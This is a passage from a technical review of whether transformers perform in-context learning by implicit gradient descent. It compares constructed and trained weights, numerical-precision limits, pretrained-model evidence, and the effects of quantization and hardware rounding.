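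Matching predictions don't prove that the algorithms match, so the weights were compared too. Dividing the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying $PW_V$ by the same number removed the free scale factor between them. After this correction, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer whose weights were the average of the two sets also had the same loss. Averaging two unrelated solutions would normally raise the loss, so this is better evidence than matching predictions.

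The trained layer also behaved like a gradient step on data unlike its training data, including inputs from wider or narrower ranges, larger true weights, and normal, exponential and Laplace inputs in place of uniform ones. Larger inputs quickly raised the loss of both the trained layer and the gradient step, because they increase the curvature of the regression loss and the learning rate suits only the original range.

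One layer of linear attention trained on paired tokens learns the construction. This agrees with the theory for Gaussian inputs, in which one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. But the experiment is a weak test of precision, because one gradient step leaves a loss of about 0.2 on this task, and two layers whose predictions differed by 0.001 would have losses that differed by less than 0.001.

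### Deeper linear networks

Networks with more layers were more accurate than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs in the steepest directions. The shrinkage depends on a constant $\gamma$ and turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$.

The trained values of $\gamma$ suggest why this helps. Von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 problems with prompts of 25 examples, and a looped two-layer network learned $\gamma = 0.099$. By the formula, this value moves all the eigenvalues into the range from 0.095 to 1.5, which reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest from about 80 to 16. In their analysis, condition numbers rise steeply once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1, so the trained value is close to the largest useful one.

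For the looped network, averaging its weights with those of GD++ again left the loss unchanged. A network with five separate layers behaved almost exactly like GD++ when each GD++ step had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$. That is ten numbers in total, whereas the two matrix products in each layer have 242 entries. However, averaging the five-layer network's weights with those of GD++, using the simple scaling correction, raised the loss except for some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that layers can also rescale each other, which their correction ignores, so the higher loss doesn't prove that the weights implement something other than GD++.

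Agreement on shifted data was also weaker for deep networks with separate layers when the data were far from the training range. The experiments clipped token values to between $-10$ and 10 after every layer, both in networks with more than two layers and in the gradient-descent versions. This clipping makes both loss curves level off at large inputs, so their agreement there means less.

A twelve-layer network with feed-forward sublayers and four heads per layer, but no layer normalization, also behaved much like GD++. With softmax attention or layer normalization, both the loss and the match got worse.

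### Convergence across the layers of a standard transformer

Fu and colleagues studied a network closer to a real language model, a twelve-layer GPT-2 with softmax attention, a causal mask and separate tokens for inputs and labels. Each problem had 20 dimensions and up to 40 noiseless examples.

To see what each layer contributes, they froze the trained network and fitted a new linear readout to the output of every layer. They then compared each layer's predictions with the successive steps of known algorithms, matching the layer to the number of steps whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to its own across all the predictions in a prompt.

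Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, which is enough to reduce a relative error from 0.5 to 0.004. The number of gradient-descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last layers came close to the least-squares solution, matching about 21 Newton iterations, even on badly conditioned data.

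The result rules out one plain gradient step per layer, but it doesn't establish that the network uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found a similar linear trend when they compared the network with BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, so they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They add in a footnote that, according to later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration and converge as fast. GD++ is already such a variant, so the conflict with the earlier gradient-descent results is smaller than it looks.

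The trained network also can't be running Fu and colleagues' construction, which can perform at most four Newton iterations in twelve layers. If the network does run Newton's method, it must do more computation per layer than the construction does.

Two other experiments support this account. Transformers with a hidden size of 32 or 64 matched the least-squares solution on 20-dimensional problems, while smaller ones failed, which is consistent with needing a width proportional to $d$. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step into a limited memory, reached only about the accuracy of five Newton iterations, and their predictions fitted recent examples better than early ones.

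The error fell more slowly in the transformer's last layers. Fu and colleagues suggest that it was already so small that precise computation would have helped little. This matters for the next experiments, which test how small the error can get.

### The error levels off

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan et al., 2025) distinguishes two standards for a regression method. Under the statistical standard, its predictions are judged against the best possible ones for noisy or incomplete data. Under the numerical standard, it must solve each problem almost as accurately as the number format allows, across a broad range of problems. Gradient descent meets the numerical standard, so a network that really runs gradient descent should too.

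The experiments used noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions, enough to determine the five weights exactly. Each token held an input with its label, so the networks didn't have to pair them. The transformers were GPT-2-style networks with up to 64 layers, softmax attention, layer normalization and feed-forward sublayers. All computation used float32. The gap between 1 and the next float32 number is $2^{-23}$, so the lowest squared error one can expect is around $2^{-46}$, or $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$.

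At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient descent steps did, which agrees with what Fu and colleagues found. The gains then faded, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The best networks got no lower than a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent run to convergence reaches an error almost a million times lower.

The comparison allows gradient descent an unlimited number of steps, while a network has a fixed depth. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian differ by a factor of 25, as in the rescaling test below, gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate leaves 0.6% of the error after 64 steps and needs about 200 steps to reach float32 precision. Limited depth could therefore explain a large error, but not an error that plateaus as layers are added. When every layer reduces the error by the same factor, doubling the number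 of layers squares the total reduction. If the extra layers computed further steps of gradient descent or Newton's method, a 64-layer network would have been much more accurate than a 32-layer one, unless the 32-layer network was already close to the limit of float32.

The factor of a million is a ratio of squared errors, so the errors themselves differ by a factor of only about a thousand. A mean squared error of $10^{-8}$ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001 in each weight, and the float32 limit to an error of about 0.0000001. The networks therefore lose three of roughly seven decimal digits.

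Rounding error would hide the plateau in a network that stored its answers in a 16-bit format. Rounding the exact solutions to bfloat16, for weights drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, already gives a mean squared error of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, some 300 times the error of the transformers. Rounding to float16 gives about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. The plateau in float32 networks therefore shows that something other than the number format limits them.

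### Labels ten times larger

To meet the numerical standard, the method must also work on unfamiliar problems. Liu and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer on data matrices whose largest singular value was 5, with a ratio of 5 between the largest and the smallest. (They call this ratio the condition number. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are squares of the singular values, so $\kappa = 25$.) They then kept the same kind of inputs but made the true weights, and therefore the labels, up to ten times larger.

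This change is trivial for gradient descent. The curvature depends only on the inputs, so the same learning rate still works. When gradient descent starts from zero, the estimate and its error are ten times larger at every step. The squared error is therefore 100 times larger, and the relative accuracy stays the same.

The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of about $10^8$. For a method whose predictions scale with the labels, it would have risen by a factor of 100, about a million times less.

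This doesn't contradict von Oswald and colleagues' tests on shifted data. Their single linear attention layer had the weights of the construction, which make the prediction scale in proportion to the labels. A standard transformer lacks this property because the softmax, feed-forward sublayers and layer normalization all respond nonlinearly to scale. It would have to learn the right response from training data, which contained labels on only one scale.

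### Copying, linear maps and products

To find the cause of the plateau, Liu and colleagues split gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations and trained transformers on each. The data were sequences of 40 vectors with 20 entries each.

| Operation | Task | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy one vector to another position | $10^{-8}$ with two layers |
| Linear | Apply a linear map to every vector | $10^{-8}$ with two layers |
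| Multiply | Multiply the first ten entries of each vector by the last ten | $10^{-6}$ with eight layers |

The typical error for the products is about 0.001. Adding layers reduced the error only slowly, as did increasing the width, the number of heads or the feed-forward width in two-layer networks. Longer training also helped slowly. With a single layer, training for 1,000 times as many steps reduced the squared error by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If that rate continued, reducing the squared error from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-14}$ would take at least 100 million times as many steps.

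Liu and colleagues support this by proving that one layer of causal softmax attention with a single head can't exactly square every entry of its input for all inputs. Squaring is a special case of multiplying two entries, so the layer can't multiply exactly either.

More heads would not change this, because the output of a softmax layer still grows at most in proportion to its input.

The theorem is true but weak, because it concerns exact results on all real inputs, while a float32 implementation only has to approximate them on a limited range. It also covers only attention, and a transformer's feed-forward sublayers can approximate products. By the earlier estimate, the GeLU construction multiplies numbers around 1 in float32 with a relative error of about 0.0015%. Squared, this is roughly $2 \times 10^{-10}$, much lower than the trained networks' error.

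The networks in this experiment used ReLU by default, which makes the square function harder to approximate. If a ReLU sublayer approximates it with $n$ linear pieces, the error shrinks as $1/n^2$ and the squared error as $1/n^4$. Reducing the squared error from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-14}$ would therefore take about 100 times as many hidden units in one layer, or possibly far fewer spread over several layers. Weights that reach this accuracy exist, so the theorem alone can't explain the measured error, which is partly due to training not finding them.

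Liu and colleagues' transformers lacked gated feed-forward sublayers, which multiply directly. Many recent language models have these sublayers, so the slow progress on products may not carry over to those models.

### Networks that multiply exactly

To separate the two possible causes, Liu and colleagues turned to networks built entirely from sums and products. Their main example is BaseConv, a gated convolution. A convolution combines the vectors at different positions with fixed weights, and a gate multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a linear map of the input:

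$$\big((uW_{\text{gate}} + b_{\text{gate}}) \odot (h * (uW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{conv}})\big)\,W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $u$ is the whole input sequence, $h$ contains the convolution weights, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. One such layer can carry out each of the three operations exactly, and a fixed number of layers can carry out a gradient step.

The vectors need a length proportional to $d$ if every position can see the whole sequence. With a causal mask, the length grows as $d^2$ because the network has to collect the sums $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i$ before it can take a step. Liu and colleagues prove that both lengths are the smallest possible, up to constant factors.

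They then built the version without a mask, setting the weights by hand, and ran it in float32. Its mean squared error was about $10^{-13}$, and rounding errors did not build up noticeably even at 100 layers. This agrees with the earlier estimate for constructions that store the weight vector and keep the original data. Float32 is therefore precise enough for in-context gradient descent on problems of this size, if the layers can multiply.

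Replacing softmax attention with BaseConv, which can multiply exactly, did not make trained networks more accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained BaseConv networks to solve the whole problem, small models did as badly as transformers, and the largest did 100 times worse than transformers with the same number of parameters. These networks can represent gradient descent almost perfectly, so the limit here must come from training.

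### A training method for high precision

To solve the full problem, a network must learn the whole chain of steps from the final answer alone. Liu and colleagues made the task easier by giving the network a current estimate of the weights along with the examples and asking only for the gradient. Three BaseConv layers can compute this gradient exactly. But with the usual Adam optimizer, the loss stopped improving long before it reached the float32 limit, even though the gradients and the learning rate had not reached zero.

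The main cause was random variation between training batches. Each batch is a small sample of problems, so its gradient differs from the average gradient over all problems. Close to the solution, the average gradient is tiny, and this variation can hide it. Liu and colleagues measured this by computing gradients on several batches at the same point in training and averaging the cosine similarity between them. Training stopped making progress when the similarity dropped.

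Their training method uses this measurement to set the learning rate. The rate gradually falls while the batches agree, so that the weights can settle, and rises again when the batches disagree, to move the weights out of the region where they are stuck. The method also averages Adam's updates over time, which by itself lowered the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

With 2.5 million training steps, this brought two three-layer networks, BaseConv and linear attention without a causal mask, to an error of about $10^{-13}$ on the gradient task. Neither had feed-forward sublayers or layer normalization. When Liu and colleagues used these networks to supply the gradients for ordinary gradient descent, the final solutions had an error of about $10^{-12}$.

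| Model | How the weights arose | Task | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, up to 64 layers | Standard training | Full solution | $10^{-8}$ |
| BaseConv in place of attention | Standard training | Full solution | About $10^{-5}$ |
| BaseConv, up to 100 layers | Set by hand | Many gradient steps | $10^{-13}$ |
| BaseConv or linear attention, 3 layers | High-precision training | One gradient | $10^{-13}$ |
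| BaseConv, 6 layers | High-precision training | Four gradient steps | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The last row is as far as the method went. Two steps in one network gave an error of $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ and four gave $3.1 \times 10^{-10}$, but with more steps training became unstable. Layer normalization made deeper networks trainable at the price of an error at least 1,000 times larger for small numbers of steps. On the single-gradient task, adding feed-forward sublayers and layer normalization raised the error by a factor of up to a million. (The network with feed-forward sublayers also needed a gentler learning-rate schedule, so the architecture may not be responsible for all of its loss.)

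The network reached high precision on single gradient steps that it learned with direct supervision, and an outside program then repeated those steps. In the constructions, in-context gradient descent runs all the steps in one forward pass, and no network in these experiments learned to do that to float32 precision.

### The same accuracy, different behaviour elsewhere

The trained three-layer BaseConv and standard transformer were about equally accurate on data like their training data. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the labels, BaseConv's loss of accuracy was 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. Linear attention did about as badly as the transformer. The repeated steps diverged once the labels were more than four times their original size.

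This result is awkward for the constructions, because Proposition 1 uses linear attention, which can compute the gradient exactly for labels of any size. Evidently, a training error of $10^{-13}$ did not guarantee that the network had learned the gradient formula.

Liu and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it, but the degree of the terms each model can compute may explain it. The gradient contributes terms such as $(w^\top x_i)\,x_i$, which are products of three entries. A linear-attention layer can triple the degree of its input, so three layers can produce products of up to 27 entries. A BaseConv layer can only double the degree, so three layers produce products of at most eight. Training can make the unwanted terms very small on the training data without removing them. If every entry in such a term becomes four times larger, a product of eight entries grows by a factor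 of about 65,000, and a product of 27 entries by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{16}$. If this is the reason, a lower training error would delay the failure but not prevent it.

The single layer of von Oswald and colleagues could produce far fewer stray terms, because it could multiply at most three entries together. The network's small size may therefore partly explain the close match they found on shifted data.

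### A harder problem

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task from scientific computing. Each prompt gives 25 examples of an unknown differential equation's inputs and solutions, and the network has to predict the solution for a new input. This reduces to a badly conditioned least-squares problem, with singular values that differ by a factor of around $10^8$.

A twelve-layer transformer with nine million parameters reached an error of about $10^{-4}$, and increasing the depth from four to 24 layers did not significantly reduce the error. On equations or inputs outside the training range, its error rose to around 1. A three-layer BaseConv network learned the gradient. When applied up to 10,000 times, it reached an error of about $10^{-10}$ and followed true gradient descent closely, even on unfamiliar equations. Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They suggest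 that the depth at which transformers stop improving depends on the problem, and that the $10^{-8}$ plateau is not a general constant.

### How much accuracy prediction needs

One could reasonably reply to these findings that in-context learning is a statistical task and never needs ten correct digits, because noise in real labels limits the accuracy of every method.

With 20 examples in five dimensions and Gaussian inputs, label noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives exact least squares an average squared error of $\sigma^2/14$ in each weight. Noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ is small for labels that typically have a size of about 2, but it causes an error of $7 \times 10^{-6}$, around 700 times the plateau. The plateau exceeds the error from noise only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.0004.

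Noise also limits how much further training can lower the loss. If the label noise has standard deviation 0.01, the loss on new labels can't fall below 0.0001, so reducing the network's own error from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-14}$ would lower the loss by only about 0.01%. This fits the suggestion of Fu and colleagues that the last layers had little left to improve. Random variation between batches also easily hides such a small remaining gradient. A plateau at $10^{-8}$ is thus compatible with a network that learned an iterative method but stopped improving because refining it further would barely lower the loss.

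But the reply weakens the claim that trained transformers run the constructed algorithms, because that claim rests largely on matching predictions and errors. If only the first few digits matter for the loss, the loss does not favor gradient descent over any other method that gets those digits right. For one layer of linear attention, the trained weights match the construction and settle the question, but there is no comparable evidence from the weights of standard transformers.

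Noise also wouldn't usually hide the failure on larger labels, because an increase in squared error by a factor of $10^8$ would be visible in most practical uses. Changing units from metres to decimetres makes labels ten times larger, and the predictions of least squares and gradient descent grow by the same factor. Those of the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained do not, so outside its training range it isn't computing either algorithm, even approximately. Training on labels of many sizes might fix this, but the network could then be learning a separate response for each range rather than the general rule.

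## Pretrained language models compared with the constructions

Unlike regression-trained transformers, language models are trained on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from a prompt is a by-product of that training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results about regression-trained transformers are therefore poor evidence about language models.

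The constructions prove that, for a given task, some transformer weights perform gradient descent in context. Shen and colleagues reject the much stronger claim that every transformer pretrained on text does so for every well-defined task, though they concede that this claim may be too general to be reasonable. They object to the factor $1/N$ in $P$, and they also cite the weights of real models, the effect of example order, and a direct comparison with fine-tuning.

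### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

In Proposition 1, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ contain a single 1 for each input dimension and zeros everywhere else. Shen and colleagues give the input and the label 4,096 dimensions each, the vector length of LLaMA-7B. Each matrix has 4,096 ones among 67 million entries, so 99.994% of it is zeros. A LLaMA-7B token has only 4,096 entries in total, but splitting them equally between input and label gives nearly the same share, 99.988%. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros if $W_0$ had no zero entries.

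Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so Shen and colleagues counted the entries below a small threshold in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J and found a far smaller share than the construction requires. However, this count depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying $W_K$ by 10 and dividing $W_Q$ by 10 changes the count for both matrices but leaves every attention score the same.

A more serious problem is that the zeros belong to the coordinate system, not to the algorithm. As with a learned embedding, the weights can absorb a rotation $R$ of every token. The products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$ become $R W_K^\top W_Q R^\top$ and $R P W_V R^\top$. For the running example, with $W_0 = 0$ and a rotation by 45 degrees, the two products change as follows:

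$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} -0.025 & 0.025 \\ 0.025 & -0.025 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No zeros remain, but the scores are still 3 and 6, and rotating back still gives a prediction of 1.5. Dense weights are therefore not evidence against the construction.

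Some quantization methods rely on the same fact. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rotate the input to every linear layer of a language model before rounding it, and undo the rotation afterwards. In exact arithmetic this has no effect on the layer's output, but it spreads the numbers more evenly over the entries being rounded. The largest entry was 7 to 47 times the root-mean-square entry without rotation, and about 3.5 to 3.9 times after a full rotation. Training therefore favours some coordinates over others, but a network that ran gradient descent would not have to keep inputs and labels in those coordinates.

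### Rank and structure as a better test

Rotation leaves several properties of the two products unchanged, and these could serve as a test. With $W_0 = 0$, the construction has the following properties in any rotated coordinate system:

- $W_K^\top W_Q$ is symmetric, and its rank is the input dimension. All its nonzero eigenvalues are equal and positive.
- $P W_V$ has the eigenvalue $-\eta/N$ in the label directions and 0 in all others.
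- The product $(W_K^\top W_Q)(P W_V)$ is zero, because attention writes only to directions that the scores ignore.

Preconditioned gradient descent would relax the condition on equal eigenvalues. Softmax attention would need two heads, with the scores negated in one of them.

The head dimension in pretrained models also limits the rank. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) lists head dimensions between 64 and 256 for the Pythia and GPT-2 models. The largest Pythia model in the study has 32 heads of dimension 128 per layer, for a width of 4,096. Neither product can have a rank above 128 in any of these heads, so a single head could take a gradient step only on inputs and labels with at most 128 dimensions. Several linear-attention heads that use the same values could divide an input with more dimensions between them, because their scores add up. The $4{,}096 \times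 4{,}096$ identity block in the calculation by Shen and colleagues doesn't correspond to any single head.

Shen and colleagues measured the individual matrices, not these products. Measuring the products in LLaMA would also be more complicated than in the proof, because LLaMA's position encoding makes the attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Even a match would need support from other evidence, because a head that copies labels from similar examples can have the same $W_K^\top W_Q$.

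### Weights that keep changing

Shen and colleagues also compared GPT-J checkpoints between 310,000 and 380,000 pretraining steps. With eight examples per prompt, accuracy on four text classification tasks stayed nearly the same, while the key, query and value matrices kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning arises from a family of weights, and that a proof for one setting is not enough.

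Many different weights also implement the same construction. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_V$ with $A W_V$ and $P$ with $P A^{-1}$ gives the same output. In a head of dimension 128, $A$ has 16,384 entries that can vary. Rotations of the residual stream add many more free parameters.

The argument would also rule out whatever algorithm GPT-J does use, because the model's weights drifted while its accuracy stayed the same. Drift therefore can't count against gradient descent in particular. The measurement also averages over all the weights of these matrices, so it can't show whether a small group of heads kept computing the same function.

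### The order of the examples

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order makes no difference. But the order of the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answer. Shen and colleagues prove that any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must therefore depend on the order.

This excludes Proposition 1 as stated, with exact sums and no causal mask, but not the masked version, whose predictions depend on the order of the examples. In the earlier example with a noisy second label, the masked network approached a prediction of 7.5 with the examples in one order and 6 in the other. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey from 2026, reports the general result that the construction becomes online gradient descent under a causal mask, updating the model after each example. Its step size does not decay, so it is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

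Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the construction of Akyürek and colleagues processes examples one at a time, so it depends on their order. To cover such methods, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight examples from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, and Adam, with batches as small as one example. They measured how much the output probabilities over the vocabulary varied across ten random orders. In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than fine-tuning. The result was the same for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

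But these runs lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the examples, and Shen and colleagues evaluated them only every 20 epochs. The construction makes a single pass. The order of the examples can matter much less after many passes than after one. For example, a linear model could train on the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ with labels 1 and 2, starting from zero weights and adding half the error times the input after each example. The correct prediction for the input $(0, 1)$ is 1. After one pass, the model predicts 0.75 if trained in the given order and 1 if trained in the reverse order. After twenty passes, the two predictions differ by only 0.001.

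Shen and colleagues observed the same trend, with sensitivity to example order falling as fine-tuning went on. Their experiment shows that prolonged fine-tuning is less sensitive to order than in-context learning, but it does not test a single pass of fine-tuning.

### LLaMA-7B against fine-tuning

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same examples in two ways. They either put one, two, four or eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on these examples for 200 epochs, at several learning rates, and then tested it without examples. The tasks were AGNews, SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), and CB and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another).

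They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. Fine-tuning only the value matrix stands in for training the implicit linear model of the constructions, whose starting weights are part of $W_V$. They could not feasibly test every subset of weights, so they picked the layer at random from the middle of the network or from its last four layers.

Besides accuracy, they compared the ten most probable next tokens, both by how many tokens the two lists share and by how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens are. In-context learning and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well:

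| Examples used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on SST-2 | On AGNews | On CB | On RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With only one example, some variant of fine-tuning matched the accuracy of in-context learning on every task, but the matching variant changed from task to task, and its output probabilities still differed from those of in-context learning. The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning was about as large in three smaller models, the smallest of which was GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters.

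This is good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B does not have the same effect as fine-tuning the model, but much weaker evidence about the constructions. Fine-tuning a value matrix sends gradients through all the later layers and changes a matrix with millions of entries. The construction in Proposition 1 fits a linear model to vectors in the prompt, which doesn't require gradients through later layers. LLaMA-7B also has 32 layers, so at one step per layer it could take at most 32 steps, while 200 epochs of full-batch descent take 200.

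Shen and colleagues also compared the output probabilities of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, and most pairs had little overlap too. Because two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, low overlap does not show that a method isn't gradient descent.

### Similarity scores of untrained models

The claim that Shen and colleagues dispute comes partly from Dai and colleagues (2023), who reported that examples in a prompt change a GPT-style model's internal states much as fine-tuning does. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on a 1.3-billion-parameter model of the same kind and found that the evidence was weaker than it looked.

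One of the scores compares attention outputs. It takes the change from the output without examples to the output with examples in the prompt, and the change caused by fine-tuning, and computes the cosine similarity of the two. The original version scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting. Deutch and colleagues show that this creates similarity where there is none. Let $z$ be the original output, and let $r$ and $r'$ be unrelated random changes, each with squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Both new outputs have length $2\lVert z\rVert$, so the differences after scaling are

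$$\frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

They share the term $-z$, which gives a cosine similarity of 1/4. Deutch and colleagues measured a lower scaled score for actual fine-tuning, averaging 0.187 over six tasks. Without the scaling, the score was 0.102.

They then ran the same comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. The table shows their scores averaged over five tasks. The attention-map score compares changes in attention scores before the softmax.

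| Model | Attention outputs | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, with trained embeddings and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the average similarity of attention outputs, so this score is not evidence that the model learned gradient descent. The result for attention maps is less clear, because on one sentiment task their similarity score was 0.31 for the trained model and 0.05 for the untrained one.

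Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference they call layer causality. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, while in fine-tuning the gradient for that layer depends on all the later ones. They tested a variant of gradient descent without this dependence. It turns each layer's output into a prediction of the next token and updates only that layer to improve the prediction. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention maps. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out side effects such as the variant's larger gradients.

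Their results count against the idea that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the model itself. They point out that the constructions instead concern gradient descent on a small separate model whose gradient has a simple formula. The constructions usually satisfy layer causality automatically. Shen and colleagues raise an objection based on order dependence, and Deutch and colleagues reply that applying gradient descent to the examples one after another easily removes it.

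### The search for circuits

None of these studies identifies a circuit for gradient descent in a pretrained language model. A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models train a smaller transformer internally, as TinT does. Shen and colleagues could try only a few of the possible sets of weights. Neither group searched the heads for the structure in Proposition 1, so these null results are limited.

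*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares two other kinds of attention heads found in a range of language models, including the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task and steers the model towards performing it. The paper treats these as distinct mechanisms, although they are correlated.

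Neither mechanism needs a gradient, though both are compatible with one. The constructions for separate input and label tokens also begin with a copying step, so the presence of copying heads doesn't show whether a model performs gradient descent in context.

### In-context learning at eight and four bits

Language models often run at lower precision than bfloat16. Quantization stores numbers on a coarse grid, with at most 256 levels at eight bits and 16 at four bits. It can apply to the weights, the activations, or the keys and values the model keeps for earlier tokens.

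Losses are small at eight bits. Across five models, *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) finds 8-bit scores within 0.77 points of bfloat16 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With 4-bit weights, scores fall by 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU and by up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Losses can be larger on long prompts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that 4-bit models lose up to 23% on average when retrieving information from 128,000 tokens.

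Scores like these measure in-context learning only if examples in the prompt help. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), they did not help an 8-bit Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, which scored 36.9 with a direct question and 32.9 with eight examples.

*KVTuner* (2025) makes a better comparison by varying the number of examples along with the precision. On GSM8K, two larger Qwen2.5 models did better with 16 worked examples, 4-bit keys and 2-bit values than with four examples and bfloat16 keys and values.

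*Kitty* (2025) finds almost no loss when keys and values both have four bits, but when both have two bits, it finds average losses of 15.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 10.2 points for LLaMA3-8B.

These keys and values are the $k_i$ and $v_i$ of the attention sum, so the results are directly relevant to the constructions. By a rough estimate, gradient descent could tolerate the rounding. With four evenly spaced levels, a rounded value has a typical error of about 10% of the range. If the errors are independent, averaging over 16 examples reduces this to 2.4%. But the same estimate holds for any other method that averages over examples, including a kernel smoother, so the fact that a model still works at low precision doesn't show which method it uses.

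The four-bit results could still count against constructions that depend on small differences. Sathyanarayanan and Xu round the input to every linear layer to four bits, including the combined output of the attention heads. Their quantizer divides the largest entry of a token's vector by 7 and rounds every entry to a multiple of the result. In the two-head softmax version of the running example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the heads return 3.149 and 2.851. This rounding changes 2.851 to 2.699 and raises the prediction from 0.149 to 0.225, an error of about 50%. With full rotation, Qwen3-4B stayed within 0.02 of its full-precision accuracy on recall from the prompt. This makes a mechanism based on one such pair of heads less likely, but a mechanism with many redundant pairs or larger score factors could survive the rounding.

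They also found that rounding small entries to zero damaged retrieval from the prompt far more than random noise of the same size did. Entries smaller than half a step round to zero. Without rotation, a few very large entries determine the step size, so most of the others are lost.

Proposition 1 would have the same weakness, because its remaining errors share a vector with inputs that don't shrink. In the running example each label is twice its input, so the layer treats the remaining error as zero once it falls below 1/28 of the label. At best, gradient descent would stop with 3.6% of the label unexplained. Retrieval and regression can therefore fail for the same reason, so here too the damage doesn't reveal which algorithm the model uses.

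### The same model on different hardware

Rounding affects individual answers more than average scores. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models in bfloat16 and float16 under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved nine only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16, although its accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16.

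The internal rounding errors were about equally large whether or not the text changed. Whether it changed depended on the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens. When that gap is close to zero, a tiny error changes which token is chosen, and all later text is then conditioned on a different token. A regression network outputs a number instead of choosing a token, so an error of the same size would barely change its output.

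Even within one number format, changing the number of processors or prompts per batch can change a model's answer, because it changes the order of additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such configurations in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Across these configurations, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.7 in float16 and zero in float32.

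This is a problem for the definition that Shen and colleagues use, in which an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning only if it gives exactly the same outputs for all inputs. By that definition, a bfloat16 model may not be equivalent to itself when run on a different machine. A workable test needs a tolerance at least as large as the difference that rounding alone produces.
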